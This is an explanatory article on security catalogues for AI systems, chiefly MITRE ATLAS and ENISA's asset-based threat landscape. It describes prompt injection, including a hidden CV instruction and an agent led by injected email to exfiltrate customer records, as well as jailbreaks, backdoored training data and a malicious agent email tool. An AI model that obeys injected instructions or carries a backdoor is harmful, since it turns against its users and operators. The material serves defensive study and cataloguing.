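# Threat knowledge bases for AI systems: how they record attacks on machine learning

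## What a threat knowledge base is and why AI systems have their own

A threat knowledge base is a maintained public catalogue of attack methods. Each entry describes one method in a fixed format, with evidence that it works and defences against it. Security teams have long used such catalogues for ordinary software. Newer ones cover artificial intelligence (AI), mainly machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best known is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" that draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Other catalogues come from European and US agencies and from non-profits. Developers use these catalogues to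 learn what could go wrong with an AI system before they release it, and analysts use them as a source of common names for what attackers do.

### The basic terms, in one break-in

The AI catalogues take most of their vocabulary from ordinary computer security. A break-in from 2023 illustrates that vocabulary. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes how a criminal group called CL0P stole data from MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to send files.

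An asset is anything worth protecting. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, lists people, information, equipment and reputation as examples. The asset CL0P wanted was the data in MOVEit's databases.

A threat is something that could do harm, even if it hasn't done any yet. The *threat source* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition that covers any circumstance or event with the potential to harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system. For example, data theft by CL0P was a threat to MOVEit's users well before May 2023, because the group had already stolen data through two other file-transfer products.

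A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that an attacker could exploit. For example, MOVEit's web application handled text from visitors in a way that let them insert commands to the database. This kind of flaw is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases.

The attack began on 27 May 2023. CL0P used the flaw to install a small hidden control program on MOVEit servers, then used it to copy data out.

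An incident is an event that happened outside a test. Each organisation that lost data to CL0P had one. If a researcher had exploited the same flaw on a laboratory server, the vulnerability and the attack would have been the same, but there would have been no incident.

### What CVE and ATT&CK record

Two older catalogues cover different parts of this case. One is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The MOVEit flaw is listed as CVE-2023-34362. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page, security staff use the records to make sure they are discussing the same issue and to coordinate their work on it. A MOVEit customer could look up the number, find the affected versions and install the patch.

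CVE does little more than name flaws. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. Defenders have many flaws to prioritise. The list gained 48,171 records in 2025, and the engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

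MITRE ATT&CK records what attackers do, mainly as tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as initial access, and a technique is a method of achieving it. A sub-technique is a narrower variant of a technique. The MOVEit advisory tags CL0P's exploitation of the flaw as T1190, ATT&CK's number for breaking in through an internet-facing program. MITRE's *Get Started* guide lists four common uses: building tools that detect known techniques, comparing reports about attackers, planning red-team exercises that imitate a real group, and finding weak areas in an organisation's defences. The guide also warns that ATT&CK covers only behaviour that someone has observed, so a team that has addressed every entry still has work to do.

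CL0P's record shows why defenders want both. The group broke into Accellion file-transfer devices in 2020 and 2021, GoAnywhere servers in early 2023 and MOVEit a few months later. Each product had a different flaw, so a patch for one did not protect the others. CL0P's behaviour changed much less. In both the Accellion and MOVEit campaigns, it exploited a flaw that had no patch yet, installed a control program and took the data. A catalogue of behaviour therefore stays useful after individual flaws are fixed.

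### How a machine-learning system works and where attackers can reach it

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides the life of a simple predictive model into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, developers typically collect examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs of road signs labelled with each sign's name. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce a "loss function", which measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. After testing, the developers deploy the model on new, unlabelled examples. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, also learn from data, much of it text from the internet. Companies often take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data.

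The model is one component of an AI system. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes the model as part of an application that gives it inputs from users, sensors or other systems and passes on its outputs. The application may also look up documents for the model to read and connect it to other software through plug-ins.

An attacker can interfere with this arrangement at many points. Someone who can write to the training data, or to a website from which a developer collects it, can influence what the model learns. A supplier can tamper with the weights or the training code. Once the system is running, an attacker may need only the ability any customer has to send it inputs and read the answers. A hostile user may also be able to affect the next version of the model, because in the architecture that Kiribuchi and colleagues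 assume, data from daily operation returns to the developers for further training.

### The main families of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made models classify stop signs as speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

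Poisoning corrupts training data, a model or stored context so that the system later misbehaves. A poisoned model has a "backdoor" if it works normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker has chosen. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted software for recognising computer worms, in 2006, and spam, in 2008.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its internal details or build an imitation. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that the copy may be worth money and can also help in preparing other attacks, such as evasion. Developers do something very similar when they "distil" a large model into a smaller one, and the main difference is whether the owner has agreed.

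Another family of attacks extracts information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the data, typically by training imitation models and comparing how they respond to records that were in their training data and records that were not. If a model was trained on a file of loan defaults, finding out that a person's record was in the file reveals that the person defaulted. Related attacks recover missing details about a person, or passages of training text that a language model has memorised.

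Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a sentence telling the model to approve the CV, and the model does. This is indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in content the model reads, and the attacker has no direct access to the system.

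Attacks that hijack AI agents usually start the same way but can have much worse consequences. An agent is a model with tools, which may let it browse the web or run commands on a computer. According to David C, designers should assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Why the older catalogues fit badly

The MOVEit flaw was in the code of specific versions of one program. When a model misreads a stop sign, there may be no faulty line of code. The software did its arithmetic correctly, and the error comes from weights the model learned from data. Some definitions of a vulnerability are broad enough to cover this. NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes weak procedures and controls as well as faulty implementation. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, adds design decisions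 and unexpected interactions between systems.

The requirements for a CVE number are harder to meet. The chip company NVIDIA, in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, proposes two tests for giving one to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never pass either test, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attempt extraction or evasion, and a separate number for every model would only repeat that fact. It allows one exception, for a file of weights that someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify and remove that particular file. If NVIDIA is right, this is a good reason to catalogue AI attacks by method, since each method applies to a whole class of models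 and a list of individual flaws would be very long and not very informative.

Weaknesses in AI systems are also hard to repair. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which make the database treat a visitor's text as data no matter what it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model receives its instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Defences against other attacks are uncertain too. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that support much of modern cryptography, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. Most defences are used because they seem to help. The mitigations in an AI catalogue,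 which are the defensive measures recorded against a technique, therefore often only make an attack less likely to succeed or limit its damage, whereas a CVE record can often point to a patch.

Attacks on AI can also look like ordinary use. After the MOVEit break-ins, defenders could search their servers for a file with a telltale name, and CISA published dozens of digital fingerprints of the attackers' program. But a CV with a hidden sentence can look like any other CV, and a query that helps to extract a model may be indistinguishable, on its own, from a customer's. Blocking suspicious phrases does little, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. To help detect attacks, David C recommends keeping detailed logs, since attackers will probably need several tries and their failed attempts may show. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence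 for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review from the telecoms company Orange, conclude that defenders need new kinds of warning sign for AI, in addition to those they already share about conventional attacks.

The older catalogues can still record new attacks on AI systems, however, even when they have no fix for them. CWE, a companion to CVE that lists types of software weakness, now has an entry for prompt injection. According to the copy on CIRCL's *CWE 1427* page, prompt injection is a subtype of an existing weakness, and a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

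### The case that most of this is ordinary hacking

Some attacks on AI companies require no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can steal the key to a company's cloud account, find a server exposed to the internet, or plant a malicious package among the free software that developers install. The older catalogues already describe these ordinary intrusions well. One argument against a separate AI catalogue is that it could draw attention to exotic attacks while the common ones continue to succeed.

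Some evidence supports this view. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that its AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get numbers, thought most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA gives the example of malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file. The cause is an unsafe file format, and using a safe one removes the risk. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two thirds of these were conventional flaws in the software used to build AI systems, and one third involved attacks on the AI itself.

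Maugeri's figures are weaker evidence than they look. They count disclosed flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that nobody exploits counts as much as one that thousands of people do. They also come from a list whose rules, at least as NVIDIA reads them, exclude most weaknesses in models, so we would expect to find few there. Attacks on models have done real damage. MITRE reports that an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system caused losses of over $77 million.

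The two kinds of catalogue seem best treated as complements, which is also how MITRE presents ATLAS and ATT&CK. Vassilev and colleagues accept that many AI systems face conventional attacks too and leave those to the older taxonomies, while Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that a reader already has conventional defences in place. A company without those defences should probably set them up first. The boundary between AI attacks and conventional ones is less sharp for agents, because an attack that begins with a sentence in an email can end with stolen files.

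### The main AI catalogues

Six catalogues recur throughout the field, and people consult them for different questions.

- MITRE ATLAS arranges attack methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each point, for readers who ask how an attack on an AI system unfolds and whether anyone has carried it out.
- The threat landscape from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, maps the parts of an AI system and the threats to them, and so helps with the question of what there is to protect.
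- NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to break, and with what access and knowledge.
- Which risks should a developer deal with first? That is the question for the ranked lists from OWASP, an international software-security organisation.
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects reports of what is wrong with particular models and datasets, including, as Krawczyk and colleagues point out, bias and poor performance as well as security weaknesses.
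- The AI Incident Database records harms and near-harms involving AI systems, whether or not there was an attacker, and is the place to ask what has already gone wrong and for whom.

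## Attack stages: how MITRE ATLAS arranges tactics and techniques

Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, on 22 October 2020. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the company had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years, and many businesses had not examined the security of theirs. Eleven other organisations contributed to the matrix. One of them, the US company Two Six Labs, lists the others as Airbus, Bosch, Deep Instinct, IBM, NVIDIA, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

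The matrix's format was chosen to suit security analysts. *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a September draft of the project's page, gives the goal as placing attacks on machine learning in a framework like ATT&CK so that analysts could orient themselves in an unfamiliar subject. Microsoft also hoped that security teams would use the matrix and its case studies to stage similar attacks on their own organisations and check whether their monitoring detected them.

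MITRE launched the website for ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in June 2021. The release notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), list 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies.

ATLAS also has 16 tactics today, but the total fell in between. The creation dates in the current data suggest that MITRE replaced the imported tactics with versions reworded for AI, adding ten in January 2022 and four more between October 2023 and October 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) still listed 15 tactics in September 2025. Lateral Movement, which covers attackers who spread from one part of a victim's systems to another, was the last to return.

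### What the data file contains

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file that other programs can read. The website shows a matrix with one column for each tactic and its techniques underneath. The July 2026 version of the file contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, with the latest changes dated 31 July (MITRE, 2026). The case studies are numbered past 50.

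ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. Its April 2026 release for business networks had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It had 44 mitigations, which is similar to the number in ATLAS.

### The fourteen tactics with ATT&CK counterparts

Two tactics cover preparation. In Reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target's AI, perhaps by reading papers the target's researchers have published or by finding out which documents its chatbot looks up. In Resource Development, the attacker builds, buys or steals resources for the attack, such as accounts, computing power, or a public model that resembles the target's.

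Initial Access covers how an attacker first gets into a system, for example through a stolen password, a phishing message or a supplier's component that the attacker has tampered with.

Five tactics cover gaining and keeping control. Execution means running the attacker's code. Persistence means keeping a foothold when the victim restarts a machine or changes a password. AI offers some new ways to do this. For example, an attacker can plant a false "memory" in a chatbot that stores facts about its user, and the chatbot will use it in later conversations. Privilege Escalation means getting higher permissions, and Defense Evasion means avoiding detection. Credential Access means stealing account names and passwords, which sometimes turn up in internal documents that a company's AI assistant can search.

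Once inside, an attacker may use the Discovery tactic to learn what the victim's systems contain and Lateral Movement to spread through them. MITRE points out that AI agents are useful to take over because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account. Collection means gathering the data or models the attacker is interested in. Command and Control means communicating with machines the attacker has taken over. Microsoft's incident responders found espionage malware, SesameOp, that received its commands through OpenAI's API. Such traffic is hard to distinguish from a company's normal use of AI.

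Exfiltration and Impact cover what the attacker finally takes or damages. Exfiltration includes copying files out of a network and extracting a model by sending it queries. Impact includes overloading an AI service, running up its owner's bills and making its answers so unreliable that people stop trusting them. MITRE also lists a technique for harms outside the system, such as financial loss to its users.

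### The two tactics that ATLAS adds

The tactics AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no ATT&CK reference. Both cover cases where the attacker can do most of the work without breaking into anything, which is rare in ordinary hacking.

AI Model Access covers how the attacker gets to use or examine the model. In the MOVEit case, CL0P had no business being on its victims' servers, so its presence there was already a breach. Someone who attacks a model may be a paying customer. MITRE describes four kinds of access, each with its own technique:

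- With full access, the attacker has the model's design and weights.
- With access to the model's programming interface (API), the attacker can send inputs and read the answers.
- An attacker can also reach a model indirectly, through a product that uses it.
- If the model takes data from cameras or other sensors, the attacker can change what is in front of them.

The kind of access limits what the attacker can do next. An attacker with full access to an image classifier can directly calculate the change to a picture that would best fool it. An attacker with only the API has to try many pictures and check the results. This is generally less effective, and the owner may be monitoring the queries.

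In AI Attack Staging, the attacker tailors an attack to a particular model. Techniques include training a stand-in for the target model, called a proxy, crafting inputs that fool the proxy, and checking that the attack works. For example, in 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security wanted to get malicious emails past ProofPoint's filter, which scored messages by the words in them. They built an imitation of the filter and used what they learned from it to write emails that the real filter scored favourably. A defender is unlikely to notice this work if the attacker does it on their own computers, and MITRE accepts that such techniques are hard to mitigate.

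This tactic is hard to separate from Resource Development, since a proxy model is also a resource. The difference seems to be how specific the work is to one target. An attacker can use a rented server against anyone, but a copy of ProofPoint's filter is mainly useful against ProofPoint.

### A technique record, field by field

Phishing is a convenient example because people outside security know what it is. Its record has these main fields:

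| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0052 | "AML" is short for adversarial machine learning and "T" for technique |
| Description | Attackers send deceptive messages to gain access to a victim's systems, and generative AI helps them do it at scale | What the attacker does, with links to related techniques |
| Platforms | Enterprise | The kind of system involved; the other options are Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI |
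| ATT&CK reference | T1566 | The matching ATT&CK technique |
| Created | 25 October 2023 | When the record was new |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 | The latest edit |
| Maturity | Realized | The strength of the evidence that attackers use it |

"Enterprise" means an organisation's ordinary computers and accounts, so this technique does not require the victim to have any AI. A record can have several platforms; Training Data Poisoning, for instance, has all three AI labels.

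The ATT&CK reference connects the two catalogues. An analyst who knows CL0P's break-in as T1190 can find the same behaviour in ATLAS as AML.T0049, which refers back to T1190. Only 28 of the 101 techniques in the July file have such a reference, but the overlap is slightly larger. For example, User Execution, in which a victim opens something harmful, is in both catalogues, but its ATLAS record has no ATT&CK reference.

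Most technique records have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, which suggests that MITRE edited them in bulk. A recent date is therefore weak evidence that anyone has reconsidered a record's content.

A sub-technique takes its parent's number and adds three digits. Phishing (AML.T0052) has two sub-techniques. In AML.T0052.000, the attacker sets up a language model to talk with targets and coax information out of them. In AML.T0052.001, the attacker imitates a trusted person's voice or face. MITRE's examples include a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, in which criminals allegedly used a deepfake of its chief financial officer.

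MITRE also keeps a record for each mitigation and links it to the techniques it addresses. User Training (AML.M0018), for example, includes teaching staff to recognise phishing attempts and deepfakes. Each record has a description, a category and tags for the lifecycle phases in which to apply the mitigation. MITRE categorises 17 of the 37 mitigations as technical measures specific to AI, 12 as ordinary cybersecurity measures and seven as policies. The remaining one, keeping an AI red team, belongs to all three categories.

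A case study connects techniques to an actual attack. It starts with a summary, followed by the attacker, the target, who reported the attack, when it happened, and whether it was an incident or an exercise. A procedure then breaks the attack into steps and matches each step to a technique. For example, the LAMEHUG case study covers malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. The attackers sent a malicious file from a compromised government email account (Phishing). Once running, the malware prompted a language model to write commands for the infected computer (Generate Malicious Commands, AML.T0102). It then collected files and sent them out.

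Since October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), each technique's page has also shown examples from the case studies. A reader who doubts that a technique is practical can go straight to an attack that used it.

### A worked example: the poisoned Postmark tool

ATLAS case study AML.CS0053 describes a tool that stole emails from people who used it with AI agents. The tool took its name from Postmark, a commercial email service. It was an MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to an outside service through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The security company Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

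MITRE cites Koi's report in two of its technique records, and several other techniques fit the attack closely. The steps below match the attack to techniques based on their descriptions. Another analyst, or the official case study, could reasonably divide the attack differently.

1. The attacker prepared an email tool and published it on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The tactic is Resource Development. The technique is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, in its variant for agent tools (AML.T0115.002).
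2. The early versions were harmless. After people had started to use the tool, the attacker released an update that secretly copied their emails. This is an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109). Developers tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it, so a later update may get past them. The tactic could be Defense Evasion, for this reason, or Initial Access, because the update is how the attacker gets in.
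3. Users installed the altered version and connected it to their agents. The tactic is Initial Access, and the technique is AI Supply Chain Compromise through an AI agent tool (AML.T0010.005).
4. The malicious code stayed in place as part of a working tool. MITRE calls this AI Agent Tool Poisoning, and the variant is Implementation (AML.T0110.001), because the harmful part was in the program's code. It fits Persistence, since installed copies can go on misbehaving after the registry has removed the package.
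5. A user asked an agent to send an email, and the agent called the tool. The tactic is Execution. The technique is User Execution with a poisoned agent tool (AML.T0011.002).
6. The tool sent the email as requested, but added the attacker as a blind-copy recipient, whom the other recipients could not see. The tactic is Exfiltration, and the technique is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086).

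The language model worked correctly at every step, choosing a suitable tool and giving it the right message. The attack used no prompt injection, and MITRE notes that this kind of poisoning works without the model processing any malicious instructions.

This affects which mitigations would have helped. ATLAS recommends that a person approve an agent's important actions first (AML.M0029), but a user who approved every email would probably have noticed nothing, because the tool added the extra recipient after it received the message. Checks that run outside the agent and inspect what its tools send out (AML.M0033) might have caught the attack. A list of the components in each AI system (AML.M0023) would have helped victims find the tool after Koi's warning.

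The attack also used neither of the tactics that ATLAS added to ATT&CK's, because the attacker neither needed access to a model nor adapted the attack to one. Those tactics date from a time when most research was about fooling or copying a model. An attack on an agent can look much more like an ordinary intrusion that enters through a new kind of software component. MITRE advises that if a package only uses an agent tool to deliver conventional malware, "malicious package" may be a better description than "tool poisoning". The Postmark tool counts as tool poisoning because it corrupted the job it claimed to do.

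### Are tactics really stages?

The matrix runs from Reconnaissance on the left to Impact on the right, but the definitions do not require an attack to follow that order. Tactics are goals, so an attacker can pursue the same one more than once, or two at the same time. The Postmark attack mostly follows the order of the matrix, but many others do not.

Exfiltration is near the end of the matrix, after AI Attack Staging, but it can come first in an actual attack. For example, an attacker may steal a model, study it offline and use what they learn to craft inputs that fool the original. AI Model Access is hard to place at any single point because, by MITRE's definition, attackers may use different levels of access throughout an attack, from staging to impact.

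Some techniques serve several goals. The clearest example is LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), which means getting a large language model to ignore its safety rules. MITRE connects it with three tactics:

- It is Defense Evasion if the attacker wants to get past the model's safeguards, for instance to make it reveal information.
- It is Privilege Escalation if the attacker wants to use tools that the model would otherwise refuse to operate.
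- It can serve Command and Control if the attacker wants to turn an agent into a channel for sending orders to a compromised system.

The attacker could type the same words in all three cases, so an analyst who has only the text of the jailbreak cannot tell which tactic to record and needs to know what the attacker did next. Poisoning also falls under more than one tactic. MITRE mentions poisoned models or data in its definitions of Persistence and AI Attack Staging, and also treats tampered datasets as a form of supply chain compromise.

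Other attacks skip most of the tactics in the matrix. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California using stolen identities. The claims had to pass checks by ID.me, a company that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. He made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison. He had to prepare materials, use a product that contained a model and fool its checks, but he didn't need to run code, steal a password from a computer or move through a network.

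The replication of GPT-2 is an even more extreme case, because nobody entered or even queried OpenAI's systems. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of this language model because it feared misuse. Researchers at Brown University then built their own version from published information and open-source materials. ATLAS nevertheless includes the replication as an exercise.

Agents cause a different problem by speeding up attacks. In one exercise, researchers from the security company Zenity built a customer service agent modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey, then attacked it by email. They found which inbox the agent read and used prompt injections to learn what tools and data it had. They then wrote a prompt that made the agent retrieve private customer records and email them out. Their preparation had recognisable stages, but the final message made the victim's own software carry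 out Collection and Exfiltration in one action. Defenders may therefore have very little time to detect an attacker gathering data and stop them before it leaves.

The matrix works better as a checklist of attacker goals than as a sequence. A security team can check, column by column, whether it would notice an attacker pursuing that goal. An empty column in a case study is not evidence that the investigators missed something. The procedure in each case study is a better source for the order of events in that attack.

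### What ATLAS gains from sharing ATT&CK's format

One benefit is that a single record can describe an attack that combines ordinary ATT&CK techniques with attacks on a model. Microsoft's red team once set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. It used a valid account and copied data out, both ordinary ATT&CK techniques, and also used inputs designed to fool a model. A catalogue of machine-learning attacks alone would omit the account use and the data copying. A security team and a machine-learning team might then each look only at its own part of the attack and miss the connection.

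Another benefit is that MITRE can reuse software. MITRE's ATLAS page on the code-sharing site GitHub includes adapted versions of the ATT&CK Navigator, a web program for annotating the matrix, and of a Python package for working with the data. MITRE also converts ATLAS into STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information. In 2023, MITRE released additions to Caldera, its existing program for simulating attackers, so that teams could use it to rehearse ATLAS techniques.

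The familiar format probably also helps MITRE recruit contributors. CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business were among the organisations that worked with MITRE on a recent expansion (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Companies like these already have security staff who think in tactics and techniques, and it would be harder to get their help with a scheme they had to learn from scratch.

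### Where the shared format causes trouble

The same term can mean different things in ATLAS and ATT&CK. In ATLAS, MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector. But when an attacker jailbreaks a chatbot, the AI is the target, and the defences are its own safety rules. Masquerading, or disguising a harmful file as a legitimate one, may be aimed at a human user with no AI involved. These are different problems for a defender, but ATLAS puts them in one column because ATT&CK had a column with that name.

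In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The ATLAS file from July still has the single older tactic, so an organisation that combines the two catalogues has to decide for itself which new tactic each ATLAS Defense Evasion technique belongs in.

References between the catalogues can also be wrong. ATLAS has one technique for exploiting a software flaw to steal credentials and another for exploiting one to get around defences, and both have the reference T1211. Since the techniques have different goals, at least one of the references is probably a mistake. The error is small, but a program that translates between the catalogues would reproduce it.

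The most serious difficulty is that ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap. In October 2026, ATT&CK added techniques that focus on AI or use it, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Two analysts could now file the same attack under different numbers, one from each catalogue.

ATLAS has a clear advantage over ATT&CK for extraction, evasion and the training of proxy models, but a much smaller one for attacks on agents. An ATT&CK user who had never opened ATLAS would understand most of the Postmark attack, in which someone published a package, waited for people to trust it, and then changed it to steal their data.

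## Assets: how ENISA maps what an attacker can target

ATLAS starts from what an attacker wants to achieve. Another approach is to list everything that needs protecting and then ask what could happen to it. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays might list the scans, the diagnoses attached to them, the trained model, the computers it runs on and the staff who maintain it. The hospital would then ask how someone could steal, corrupt or destroy each of these, and how each could fail without an attack.

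The fullest example of this approach is ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat landscape report, which is a public agency's survey of the threats to a sector or technology. Apostolos Malatras and Georgia Dede of ENISA edited it with help from a working group of 15 people from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, universities, and public bodies such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The group drew on specifications, white papers and research, but did not try to evaluate the assumptions in them. The resulting report maps what could go wrong and, unlike ATLAS, has no case studies of actual attacks.

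ENISA counts some things that no company owns as assets. For example, it argues that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the assets to protect include people's freedom to exercise their rights as well as the data about them.

### The method

ENISA's annual threat landscapes also begin with critical assets. For AI, ENISA describes five steps:

1. Decide which security properties the system should have.
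2. Map the system's components, how they interact and what they depend on outside the system.
3. Identify the assets that need protection.
4. Identify threats that could make an asset lose one of the properties.
5. Work out, usually from known attacks, whether the system is vulnerable to those threats.

The 2020 report covers the first four steps for AI in general. ENISA left most of the fifth step for later because it depends on the particular system.

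The main properties are the three traditional ones in security: confidentiality (only authorised people can see something), integrity (nobody has wrongly altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). ENISA derives ten more from these, including safety, explainability and accountability. For example, a loss of integrity can reduce accountability by making it harder to show who was responsible for an action. The ten derived properties do little to distinguish one threat from another, because under ENISA's rules a loss of integrity alone affects seven of them.

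### Twelve phases and six categories of asset

ENISA mapped the system as a lifecycle with 12 phases, starting with defining the business goal. Four phases deal with data: ingestion (collecting it), exploration, pre-processing (cleaning and labelling it) and feature selection (keeping the parts most useful to the model). Another four deal with the model: selection or building, training, tuning (adjusting settings the model cannot learn from data) and transfer learning (starting from a model someone else trained). The last three are deployment, maintenance and "business understanding", in which the company assesses what the system is worth to it.

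ENISA then identified the most relevant assets in each phase. Its annex describes 72 of them, in six categories:

| Category | Number of assets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data sets, training data |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, model parameters, trained models |
| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, cloud providers, end users |
| Processes | 13 | Data collection, data labelling, model maintenance |
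| Environment and tools | 16 | Software libraries, processors, monitoring tools |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data indexes, model architecture |

"Artefacts" is the vaguest category. It includes policy documents, charts, software frameworks and the company's business model. ENISA seems to have used it for project outputs that fit no other category.

Counting people as assets makes sense because an AI system depends on what its developers know, but it also causes some confusion. ENISA's entry for insiders who deliberately expose data or models lists "actors" as the affected asset, although the main damage is to the data and models.

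### Threats with and without an attacker

ENISA sorts threats into eight categories:

- Nefarious activity and abuse covers most deliberate attacks, including poisoning and evasion.
- Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking includes the theft of data while it is moving between systems.
- Physical attacks include damage to the hardware on which a model runs.
- Unintentional damage includes a developer's mistake that exposes data.
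- Failures or malfunctions include missing documentation and the breakdown of a cloud provider.
- Outages are losses of a network or other infrastructure.
- Disasters include fires, floods and earthquakes.
- Legal threats include a supplier that breaks data protection rules.

ENISA counts 74 threats. Some are in more than one category because they can happen deliberately or by accident, so the annex has 96 entries. Of these, 47 are in the five categories that need no attacker: unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters and legal threats.

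This breadth is useful to someone who runs a system. If a hospital trains a model on mislabelled scans, the model will be unreliable whether a saboteur or a tired employee mislabelled them, and a second person checking the labels could catch the errors in either case. But the list also includes some threats that have little to do with security. One of its legal threats is "vendor lock-in", or dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA accepts is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

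### A worked example: training data

ENISA defines training data as the initial data from which a model adapts its internal parameters. This asset appears in three phases: model selection or building, training, and transfer learning.

ENISA classes the same data as other assets before it becomes training data. Suppose a developer collects photographs of road signs. During ingestion, a photograph is "raw data". Once someone labels it "stop sign", it is part of a "labelled data set", which belongs to pre-processing. If the developer adds a cropped copy to get more examples, the result is an "augmented data set". A security team that looked up only training data could therefore miss tampering in the earlier phases.

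ENISA links each threat to categories of asset, not to individual assets. These are some of the threats it links to the Data category that clearly apply to training data:

| Threat | Category | What happens | Property damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks on training datasets | Nefarious activity | An attacker adds examples containing a pattern that will later trigger a wrong answer | Integrity |
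| Overloading a labelled dataset | Nefarious activity | An attacker adds random examples until no useful model can come out of the data | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Nefarious activity | An attacker uses the trained model to find out whether a record was in its data | Confidentiality, availability |
| Data theft | Eavesdropping | An attacker intercepts the data in transit or takes it from storage | Confidentiality, integrity |
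| Reducing data accuracy | Unintentional damage | Someone mixes datasets of very different quality | Integrity |
| Inadequate data quality checks | Failures | Nobody checks the data properly, and the system performs badly | Availability, confidentiality |

ENISA illustrates the backdoor threat with a surveillance camera. An attacker teaches the camera's model to associate a pattern with the label "policeman". The attacker can then wear a T-shirt with that pattern and carry a gun past the camera without setting off an alarm.

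Some of the entries are puzzling. ENISA includes membership inference under "elevation of privilege", which usually means gaining higher permissions. It also doesn't explain why poor quality checks would damage confidentiality.

"Data poisoning", ENISA's entry for putting false data into a training or validation set, is the oddest omission from the Data category. ENISA lists the affected assets as processes, tools and models, but not data. Someone who looked up the threats to their training data would find backdoors but miss the general entry for poisoning. Starting with assets is largely meant to prevent that kind of oversight.

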